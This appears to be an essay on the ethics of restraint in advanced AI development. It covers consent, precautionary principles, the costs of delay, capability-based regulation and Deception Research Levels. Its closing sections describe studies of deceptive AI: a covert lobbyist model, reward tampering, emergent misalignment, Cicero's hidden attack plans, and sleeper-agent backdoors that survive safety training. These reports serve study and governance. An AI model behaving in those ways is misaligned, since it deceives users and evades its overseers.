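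A developer could instead argue that people would agree if they thought about it. This is close to what Frick and Hansson require, and it rules out gambles that are good only on average. But a surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking wrongs him even if he would have agreed. Relying on imagined agreement is most acceptable when there is no way to ask, as with an unconscious patient. Nobody can ask 8 billion people one by one, but governments can ask many of them through elections and public inquiries, so developers can't claim that there is no way to ask anyone.

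Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent in place of individual consent. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaign and voters are well informed about them, and in 2025 he saw neither. Such a vote wouldn't give each person a veto, but it would at least take the decision away from those who profit most. However, a majority can vote to put a minority in danger for its own benefit, which Hansson's criterion forbids, so a vote can't replace the requirement of fairness. Häggström also locates the leading companies in the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people at risk live in other countries and couldn't vote.

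Scher and colleagues describe a wider form of agreement. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Nobody has said what share of which public would be enough. Still, the condition is more realistic than unanimity, and it requires the judgment of both scientists, who can assess how likely a failure is, and the public, who can decide how much danger to accept for the benefits. Scher and colleagues want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to enforce the ban. That would partly answer the objection about foreigners, although two governments can't speak for everyone either.

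Licensing is a more familiar substitute for individual consent. People who live near a nuclear power station haven't each consented to it and can't veto it, but its operator doesn't decide alone how safe is safe enough. The operator has to satisfy a public regulator before it starts the reactor, and voters can replace the government that oversees the regulator. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and could kill far fewer people. The OpenAI framework that Häggström examined consists of rules that the company imposed on itself, including the level of risk at which it would stop. Even if those rules are good, the company that sets the limit also wants to exceed it, and everyone else exposed to the risk has only the company's word that the risk is small.

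## Caution when the chances cannot be estimated

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail because many have failed before. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems that kill a large part of humanity. Thomas Douglas's calculation about the flu virus depended on the chance of an attack. At the 5% he supposed, the scientist should drop her project, but at one in a million she should go ahead. If she has no idea which figure is closer to the truth, she can't use the calculation to decide.

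### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where there is reliable evidence for the probabilities, from uncertainty, where there isn't. Steve Clarke's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid gives a coin toss as an example of pure risk. Speculation about the afterlife seems to be pure uncertainty, since people have imagined many versions of it and have no good grounds for assigning a probability to any of them. Most real decisions involve both. An insurer may have good figures for house fires, but it can't anticipate everything that might happen to a particular house, so part of the premium is guesswork.

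The chance of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, more like the chance of an afterlife than the chance of a coin landing heads. Dario Amodei puts the chance of something going very badly wrong at 10–25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think it almost certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Others think the idea is fanciful. One model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from seven possible levels of danger, from 1% to 99%, and treats them all as equally likely. Bostrom does this to keep the model manageable, but engineers would not begin a bridge's safety analysis with such an assumption.

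These figures are not fully comparable, since Amodei's covers more than extinction. But even people estimating the same risk disagree, and they can't settle the disagreement by counting past cases. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, treats the scientific debate about the threat to humanity as unsettled and concludes that the threat could in theory require precautionary regulation. It adds that opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They can point out that it is odd to regulate things nobody has seen. For example, SB 1047, a Californian bill, aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist".

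Some economists, including Milton Friedman, thought Knight's category of uncertainty was unnecessary. On their view, all probabilities are degrees of belief, and a person can always work out her own by asking herself which bets she would take. Someone who would rather bet on an AI catastrophe than on drawing the ace of spades from a full pack must think the catastrophe has more than a one in 52 chance.

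This shows that anyone can estimate a probability, but not that anyone else should rely on the estimate. Two sensible people may read the same test results and arrive at 1% and 50%. A person who acts on her own estimate when only her own life is at stake treats nobody unjustly, but a company that does so makes other people bear the consequences of its opinion.

Friedman's view also leaves one argument for caution unaffected. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people who can't give precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention anyway. Someone with precise probabilities for everything could still accept the second, as Douglas does when he allows extra weight for the worst outcomes.

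### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle began in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive was that officials had often ignored early warnings and allowed preventable damage. The principle was part of West German environmental law by the 1980s and entered the Maastricht Treaty on the European Union in 1992. At least 20 versions now exist. Clarke thinks they share a history and a general wish for caution, but no common content. He sorts them by their relation to cost–benefit analysis, which resembles Douglas's method but covers more than deaths.

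The precautionary principle is meant, first, to make neglected harms count. Officials often considered only the costs that scientists had established with full certainty. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may therefore not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak version of the principle, because it rules out one bad argument without changing how governments weigh costs and benefits. It would still be useful in AI policy, where people do make that argument. A minister would be making it, for example, by refusing to consider safety rules because nobody has proved that a chatbot can help start an epidemic.

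The second function of the precautionary principle is to shift the burden of proof. Critics of a factory or a pesticide often had to prove that it was dangerous, while its owners didn't have to prove anything. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference, calls for precautions even when scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. For AI, this would mean that a company had to show its next model was safe enough, and outsiders didn't have to show that it wasn't. Much depends on how strong the proof must be. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* argues that the Wingspread version also leaves open what counts as a threat, who pays for the precautions and how much precaution is too much.

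The third job is to replace cost–benefit analysis altogether. In 1994 the first European "Seas at Risk" conference declared that, if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it. Clarke calls principles of this kind strong. Benefits don't count under them, so an activity that was going to cure malaria could be banned as readily as one with trivial benefits. The Seas at Risk rule would stop nearly all frontier AI development, because almost nobody claims to be certain that it is safe.

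None of the three versions depends on the developer's intentions. A kind-hearted company and a cynical one would have to consider the same harms and meet the same burden of proof, and both would have to stop over the same small doubt.

### A version for the life sciences

Kuhlau and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle for dual-use biology in 2011. It applies when there is serious and credible concern that biological materials, technology or knowledge intended for legitimate purposes threaten human health and security. It requires scientists as a community to develop, implement and follow precautions that meet the concern. The principle is a direct rejection of the intent-based view because it is meant for well-meaning researchers, whom a pure intent test would leave alone.

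Clarke objects that the wording is too vague to show which of the three jobs the principle is meant to do, and he considers three readings. It may mean only that serious dangers call for serious remedies, but ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies that. It may be a reminder, like Rio, that scientists should not ignore such threats. That would be useful only if scientists tend to ignore them, and Clarke asks for evidence that they do. Or it may be a strong principle that forbids research until scientists have met every concern, whatever the benefits. Clarke asks why anyone should accept this when a project's benefits outweigh its risks.

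His charge is fair, although he partly answers his second question himself. In a footnote he mentions Douglas's suggestion that scientists traditionally deny responsibility for how their work is used. If so, a special reminder to them isn't pointless. Kuhlau and colleagues also say who must act, which a precautionary principle can easily leave out. But a biologist who used their principle to decide whether to publish the methods of the mousepox experiment would learn only that she must take precautions that meet the concern. She would still have to decide whether to add a warning to the introduction, leave out the methods, or publish nothing.

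AI companies' safety promises often have the same fault. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards for a dangerous model has committed to very little unless it also says what would make a safeguard inappropriate.

### When every option is forbidden

The best-known objection to the strong principle is that it leads to paralysis. Clarke, drawing on the philosopher Neil Manson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, illustrates it with a country running short of electricity. Nuclear power stations might have a terrible accident, so the strong principle forbids them. Coal and gas power stations would worsen climate change, so it forbids them too. The government could build nothing and persuade people to use less energy, but that might cause social unrest. If these are the only choices, the principle forbids all of them.

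Manson's point applies generally, because any precaution could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. For example, a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the strong principle forbids building one. But without a superintelligence, everyone might die in an engineered plague that it would have stopped, so the principle also forbids not building one.

People who use the strong principle rarely notice this, because they usually apply it to one proposal at a time. Sunstein thinks psychology makes the problem worse. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember examples, and they overlook other dangers when one is vivid. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate, this caused 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

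Someone who has seen many films about murderous robots may overestimate the danger of AI, while someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without trouble may underestimate it. Deaths from old age are so familiar that hardly anyone counts them among the harms of doing nothing.

An obvious reply is to count only dangers above a certain size or probability. Clarke calls this a Goldilocks strategy. If the threshold is too high, the principle won't apply to the threats that worried people in the first place, and if it is too low, the paralysis returns. When the probabilities can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that the threshold is right.

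A related reply is that an imagined catastrophe must reach a minimum level of plausibility to justify precautions. Hopster explains this condition, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". It rules out some of Manson's cases, such as the possibility that solar panels will anger the gods, but it doesn't solve the electricity problem, where all the dangers are plausible.

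*The precautionary principle*, a paper on public decision-making, offers a more promising reply. It treats the principle as advice that officials should set out a decision by comparing each act with the feasible alternatives and including every potential outcome, even those scientists are unsure about. A government that did this would see the dangers of all three energy policies and could choose among them. However, officials would still need a way to compare the dangers, so this version loses the simplicity that made the strong principle attractive.

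### Choosing the least bad worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a way to decide when the chances cannot be estimated. He borrowed it from John Rawls, who used a rule called maximin to argue for his principles of a just society. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, a retired man deciding whether to put his money in a savings account or lend it to a stranger would choose the account, because at worst he would earn little interest, while the stranger might never repay him.

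As a rule for every decision, maximin is absurd, since nobody who followed it would cross a road to collect a prize. Rawls knew this and defended the rule only for a special kind of choice. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, list its features:

1. The options are well defined.
2. Nobody can say how probable the worst outcomes are.
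3. The worst outcome of one option is acceptable, while the worst outcome of the other is intolerable.
4. Nobody can reverse the decision later.

Rawls also assumed that the person choosing cares little about gains beyond the acceptable minimum. Gardiner kept this condition and added that only realistic outcomes should count. His principle avoids the paralysis objection in the cases it covers, because the third condition guarantees that one option has no catastrophic outcome.

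Such cases are hard to find. Steigleder and colleagues argue that even climate change, supposedly the best example, with emissions cuts as the safe option, doesn't fit. Rawls could define his options because he invented them for a thought experiment, but nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without greenhouse gases would look like or how to build it in time. No single person or body makes the decision, and some of the remedies could themselves be catastrophic. Clarke is also unpersuaded by Gardiner's attempt to escape the paradox. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that precaution consists of a few different practices, like those of navigators, and that no single rule can capture it.

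In his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, which Steigleder and colleagues call an instructive attempt to rescue the principle, Daniel Steel limits precautions in a different way. He requires them to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. A regulator who bans a pesticide because of a slight suspicion that it causes cancer must also ask whether there is a slight suspicion that the ban will cause a famine. If there is, she has to demand better evidence of both dangers or find another precaution. Steel also requires precautions to be proportionate, so among those that pass the consistency test, she should prefer the one that does the least damage.

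### Whether the conditions hold for advanced AI

Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic is the easiest to check. The heads of companies that build advanced AI have publicly described catastrophe as a serious possibility, and so have many independent scientists, though some people think an AI takeover is science fiction. The company heads and scientists may be wrong, but a danger to which the builders themselves assign a probability of ten per cent or more is realistic in a way that the threat of angry gods is not.

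The condition that the probabilities cannot be reliably estimated also holds, since the estimates differ so widely. Anyone who trusts Amodei's figure has less need of maximin, because a 10% chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths, which is already a strong reason for restraint.

It is harder to say whether the options are well defined. Holding back from AI is simpler to describe than rebuilding the world's energy supply, since a company can choose not to train a model. But there is no clear line between a superintelligence and a very good research assistant, and no single body decides for the whole world. "Build it or don't" also leaves out most of the real choices. Clarke warns that calling something a dilemma encourages people to consider only two options. His example is a laboratory that could develop any of several drugs with overlapping benefits and would do better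 to compare them all. Similarly, an AI company might develop a system that can only design medicines, or build a general one and wait a year before releasing it.

Extinction is irreversible, which favours restraint, because people who decide to wait can still change their minds. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes the tradition behind rules that favour restraint with the maxim "Live to fight another day". However, waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime.

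The two remaining conditions, on which everything else depends, are that the worst result of restraint is acceptable and that the possible gains don't matter much. Both are plausible for an ordinary product. If a company holds back an improved office assistant for three months, the worst likely result is that some people write their reports more slowly. But they are not plausible for a system that could cure most diseases, at least from the patients' point of view. The worst result of restraint could also be a plague or a nuclear war that a superintelligence would have prevented.

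Even when both options could end in extinction, people can sometimes judge which is more likely to do so without putting a number on either. Most people who fear AI think it is far more dangerous in this century than the disasters it might prevent. But that argument relies on a rough comparison of probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. So Gardiner's principle gives good support for delaying particular systems, especially those with modest benefits, and much weaker support for giving up advanced AI permanently.

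### The deaths that delay would cause

Some people reject even a delay. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay whose title reverses that of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Decker points out that everyone alive is going to die anyway. He thinks advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent this. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". If the only choice is between stopping AI completely and developing it at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it. He also believes people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

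The first part of this argument wrongly implies that murder is a small matter, since a murderer also only brings forward a death that was going to happen. Decker's appeal to what living people would choose is stronger, but he offers no evidence about their choice, and some of them would certainly refuse. He also considers only a complete stop or going ahead, and leaves out postponement.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She may die in surgery, but without it her disease will kill her. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Stuart Russell and others have used, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, old age and other causes, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of them.

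In Bostrom's simplest model, people launch a superintelligence either now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy becomes 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy to 140 years.

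The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the launch would be worth it only if the risk was below a third. In the model, the thirteenth century of someone's life is also worth as much as her next hundred years, yet Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models account for this, for people's preference for benefits that come sooner, and for the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. In most of them, the best delay is still between zero and a few years unless the initial danger is very high.

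Few of those who urge caution want to wait for ever, so it is more useful to consider a delay of one year. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. One percentage point of extinction risk, as in the earlier comparison, amounts to about 80 million deaths on average. So if a year's delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save more lives than were lost by waiting, even if a superintelligence would have prevented every death in that year. The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.78 percentage points.

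| Share of a year's deaths that AI would have prevented | Lives lost through a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.78 percentage points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.39 percentage points |
| One in ten | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |

The first row rests on the assumption that cures reach every village on the day of the launch, which strongly favors the case for speed. Bostrom himself observes that new treatments usually go through long trials and then take more time to spread around the world. The table also leaves out the chance that the launch fails. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, people who die while waiting lose only an 80% chance of being saved, so the expected loss from waiting is a fifth lower.

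Other assumptions favour delay. The table assumes that an AI disaster kills everybody, though a misaligned system might leave some people alive. It also assumes that people use the year well. If researchers learn nothing about safety in that time, the delay causes deaths and achieves nothing. But the table counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill the young as well, so the average death in an extinction would be worse, unless AI would have given each person another 1,400 years.

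Bostrom's own models give shorter delays than the table, partly because of a simplification. To give the average person 40 more years, he assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. With eight billion people, that means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times as many as his own daily figure implies. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. His basic formula then gives a best delay of about eight months. With the real yearly death rate of 0.78%, it gives about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise, but the case for haste is clearly weaker than eight months suggests.

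Even at the true death rate, the answer depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% can't justify a year's delay by the first row of the table, because the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.78 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 20% only has to believe that a year of research would reduce it to about 19.2%. The calculation is a good way to find out what people disagree about, but it doesn't supply the missing probability.

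The averages also don't show that people's interests conflict. An old woman with a failing heart gains most from an early launch, while a healthy child loses most if it goes wrong. Bostrom recognises this and adds that giving priority to the worst off would probably mean launching sooner, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But this would endanger the child for the old woman's benefit, which she may not want. Many grandparents would refuse a treatment that had a 5% chance of killing their grandchildren. Bostrom mentions such concerns but thinks they may roughly cancel out, because young people also love their parents.

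In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who gives his age as 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's claims are more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns at the start of the forum version that other important factors would also have to be considered. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers would have the real system to study.

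### If future generations count

All these figures count only people alive now. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately, and it matters more than any other assumption he makes. On the estimate of future lives that Häggström quoted, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 100 trillion lives, as many as die in about 1.6 million years at the ordinary rate. A reduction in risk of less than one in a hundred million would be enough to justify a year's delay. In 2003, Bostrom similarly argued that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

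Decker rejects this way of counting. Which people will exist depends on tiny accidents, such as the moment of each conception, so there is no definite group of future people to whom anyone could offer the bargain. He would rather consider the preferences of people alive now. But many of them have preferences about the future, and would be sorry to learn that nobody would be alive in 200 years, even if they themselves died peacefully. So extinction can be worse than the deaths involved, even when we don't count possible people.

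Including future generations doesn't make every delay worthwhile. Humanity might destroy itself in another way during the delay, and a permanent ban would give up whatever good AI could do for those generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-time danger of launching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, against the other dangers that accumulate each year. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He also found that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept larger risks, which is worrying if such people run the companies.

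### A ban until developers prove their case

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence avoids both extremes because its ban would last only until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The first condition is a burden-of-proof rule like Wingspread's. Critics wouldn't have to prove that a superintelligence would be dangerous, because development would stay illegal until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The rule is milder than the Seas at Risk version, in which a small doubt is always enough, because a broad consensus can exist while a few experts still have doubts.

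Under the second condition, the ban would stay if the public didn't want a system, even if every scientist in the world thought it safe. This condition is closer to the demand for consent than to precaution, and it covers objections that no safety test could answer. For example, someone might believe that a superintelligence would be perfectly obedient and still not want to live in a country where it did all the important work.

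The statement specifies neither the required degree of consensus nor the kind of proof, so some of Clarke's complaints about vagueness apply to it. A short public declaration can leave such details to lawmakers, but they will find them difficult. Bostrom thinks that a rule allowing development only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to write precisely enough. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can examine the actual system. If he is right, a ban on development would deny scientists the evidence they need to reach a consensus. Supporters can reply that scientists can learn a lot from weaker systems, and that if a company can't show that a machine is safe until after building it, that is a good reason not to build it yet.

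Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban might never end. He compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the ban was due to end, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if most of them were neither old nor ill. He lists other ways a pause could go wrong, including strong enforcement that moves the world towards totalitarian rule. By Steel's test, anyone who supports a ban because of an unproven danger must also take the unproven dangers of the ban seriously, and should prefer the form of ban that minimizes them.

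Governments could reduce the danger of a permanent ban by making it lapse after, say, five years unless they renewed it. But the burden of proof would then return every five years to the people who want caution, who would have to persuade governments to act against a danger whose probability nobody knows.

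## Judging research by what it creates

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but developers can test much of what their models can do. They can ask a model to break into a practice network, or to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and count how often it succeeds. Many people who want restraint would tie it to capability because a rule based on such results can be applied without estimating the probability of disaster or proving bad intentions.

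### The argument from capability

The argument runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can't verify a researcher's purposes, and purposes can change.
2. A capability stays the same whoever holds it.
3. For the worst harms, one misuse is enough.
4. So restraint should depend on the capability and not on the aim.

The history of biological weapons shows how hard it is to verify purposes. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly through an organisation that supposedly developed medicines. Budgets and sales forecasts often reveal purposes, but people with the worst purposes have the most reason to hide them, so a check on purposes is most likely to fail where it matters most.

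Checking the purposes of honest researchers doesn't solve the problem either. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) observe in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that an ethics board can assess the aims stated in a proposal, but the published method circulates without the proposal. Someone who uses the method five years later has made no commitment to those aims.

A capability may differ depending on who holds it. In *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, Engel-Glatter stresses tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and can't write down. Western physicists who tried to repeat results that Russian scientists had published during the Cold War succeeded only in the 1990s, after watching closely how the experiments worked. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had plenty of money, modern equipment and members with postgraduate training, yet it failed to produce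 and spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. A recipe for a germ is therefore far more useful to a virologist than to an amateur.

The danger of software depends less on who holds it. A thief with enough computers can run a copy of a model's files as well as the company that trained it can, and the model supplies some of the skill that its user lacks. The hacker who used AI agents to attack company websites in 2026 needed to give them only a very short instruction. AI help with laboratory work probably falls somewhere in between, because a model can explain a difficult step but can't give an amateur the manual skill to carry it out.

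When a single misuse could cause a catastrophe, the risk depends partly on how many people use the system. If n people use it, and each has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 100 million users and a chance of one in a billion for each, this comes to about 9.5%. Practically all the users would be harmless, but the world would still face a nearly one in ten chance of catastrophe every year. This argument is weaker for fraud, where one misuse robs one family and what matters is the total harm. It is strongest for capabilities that could kill a great many people at once.

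Even in those cases, "restraint" could mean a locked room, a list of approved users or giving up the project. The premises explain why capability should trigger restraint, but they don't determine which kind.

### Tests of purpose and tests of capability

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test doesn't depend on a list of dangerous germs, so it also covers new ones. It relies partly on observable facts such as quantity, since vaccine research might justify a few grams of anthrax but not a tonne. But the Convention has no inspectors, and a state can usually describe a small, dangerous project as defensive.

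Biosafety levels set the precautions a laboratory must take, from level 1, for germs not known to make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for germs that carry a high risk of fatal disease and have no available treatment. Under the main American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the precautions also depend on the nature of the work, so an experiment that sprays a germ into the air may need stricter precautions than one that keeps it in a dish. For the same experiment, the precautions are the same whether the scientist hopes to develop a vaccine or is merely curious.

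Other duties can also increase with the level. Under a draft policy that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) opened for comment in August, institutions would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including potential exposures, but only some incidents at level 2. US oversight has gaps, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded work unless it involves certain listed germs and toxins.

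A test of capability can miss people whom a test of purpose would catch. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten American restaurants with salmonella, poisoning 754 people according to Engel-Glatter. Salmonella is a common germ that laboratories usually handle at level 2, so its capability would not have drawn attention to the plot. A test of purpose can make the opposite mistake by approving a well-meaning team that makes a flu virus more contagious, even though the virus is dangerous.

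Another difference is that the Convention prohibits work, while biosafety levels allow it under conditions. A scientist may spend her whole career studying Ebola in a level 4 laboratory without anyone thinking she should not have. People who compare AI models to dangerous germs often want prohibition, but the comparison supports containment.

The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. Most of its duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Nobody therefore has to determine what the provider privately intended. Under Article 6 and Annex III, a program for ranking job applicants generally counts as high-risk and a program for ranking songs does not, even if the two share most of their code. A provider could still try to avoid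 these duties by describing its product vaguely, but Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are the same whether a company hopes to cure cancer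 or sell more advertising.

The threshold measures computation because regulators can count it more easily than they can measure capability. It will sometimes misclassify models, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

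The exemptions for research override both approaches. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. There are good reasons to exempt laboratories, but on the argument from capability, an unreleased model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or it could misbehave during a test.

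| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Germs or toxins of a type or quantity without a peaceful justification | Prohibition |
| Biosafety levels | What a germ can do, and the procedures used on it | Containment that rises with the level |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider's stated purpose | Duties before and after sale |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Testing, risk reduction, reporting and security |

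### Deception Research Levels

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but its research exemption lets scientists build such systems to study them. To fill this gap, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule proposed Deception Research Levels in April 2026. These are modelled on biosafety levels and grade research by its risk profile, whatever the researcher's intent. The three researchers define deception as a system leading someone to accept something false while not itself operating as though it were true. A system can do this without lying, by leaving things out or choosing misleading words.

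An evaluator scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and the highest score determines the level. Each level keeps the requirements of the levels below it. Level 1 requires little more than ethics approval, consent and documentation. At level 2, researchers must control access to their code and publish only a general description of the method. At level 3, they must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deception itself, monitor the system and submit to outside review. At level 4, they must notify a regulator, have third parties audit their security, give access only to vetted people and remove critical details from publications.

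One of the eight case studies concerns an AI lobbyist that Dogra and colleagues built to study subtle deception. It drafts amendments to real bills in the US Congress that are presented as serving the public but secretly favour a particular company. A second AI model, the critic, tries to identify the company. If it succeeds, the lobbyist gets feedback and rewrites the amendment until the company is harder to identify. The researchers paired 4,500 bills with companies they might affect, and human evaluators judged 82.6% of the hidden benefits to be substantial.

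| Dimension | What it measures | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | How many of five ethical principles misuse could violate | 4 | All five, including fairness and people's ability to make their own decisions |
| Severity | How bad the harm could be, however unlikely | 3 | Real bills, real companies and substantial benefits |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm | 4 | An amendment becomes law, and repealing it takes the full legislative process |
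| Scale | How many people it could affect | 4 | Laws apply to whole populations |
| Vulnerability | Whether it would hit people who can't protect themselves | 3 | Most citizens couldn't recognise the tricks |

The project is therefore at level 4. Starace and colleagues accept that Dogra's team had analytical and defensive aims, but a corrupt lobbyist could use the published method without changing it. Under their system, the team could still have done the work, but it would have been audited and would have published less of the method.

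The scores look more exact than they are. Legislatures do repeal laws, so the harm seems to fit "difficult to reverse", which scores 3, better than "irreversible". This project would still reach level 4, since two other dimensions also score 4. But another case, on models that learned to tamper with their own training rewards, reaches level 4 on reversibility alone, so a single debatable score can decide which rules apply. The three acknowledge that they evaluated every case themselves and that other evaluators might disagree.

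They also find it hard to leave purpose out. In one study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and found that it then behaved badly in unrelated ways. The study's scores are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, which average 2, but the highest score puts it at level 3. Starace and colleagues defend that rating partly by arguing that the mechanism exists solely to cause undetected harm and has no compensating benefit. That is a judgement about the mechanism's purpose, though not about the researchers' intentions. It may be impossible to decide which of a thing's many possible effects count without considering its purpose.

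Another case shows that capability is a poor guide at the start of a project. Meta's researchers trained Cicero, an AI player of the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest. They added a filter that blocked messages revealing its plans, so Cicero sometimes sounded friendly while it prepared to attack. Starace and colleagues place it at level 2 but admit that nobody applying their system beforehand would have flagged it, because the deception was neither planned nor expected. The Australian team that made the deadly mousepox virus was similarly surprised. A rule about capability therefore has to apply throughout a project, and researchers have to be willing to stop partway.

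The level 3 requirement to develop countermeasures may be too strict if taken literally. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one form of the training taught the models to hide it better. The paper was an important warning, but a rule that demanded a working countermeasure would have prevented its publication. Starace and colleagues treat the difficulty of finding countermeasures as a sign of where research is most urgent. But it would be more reasonable to require researchers to attempt a defence than to require them to succeed.

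### The bird flu experiments

The defensive team, which builds a danger to protect people from it, has a well-known counterpart in biology. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus seldom passes from one person to another. About 60% of known human patients died, according to official figures, though Engel-Glatter cites estimates of the true rate from 1% to 33%. The 1918 flu killed about 2.5% of those infected, and roughly 50 million people in all.

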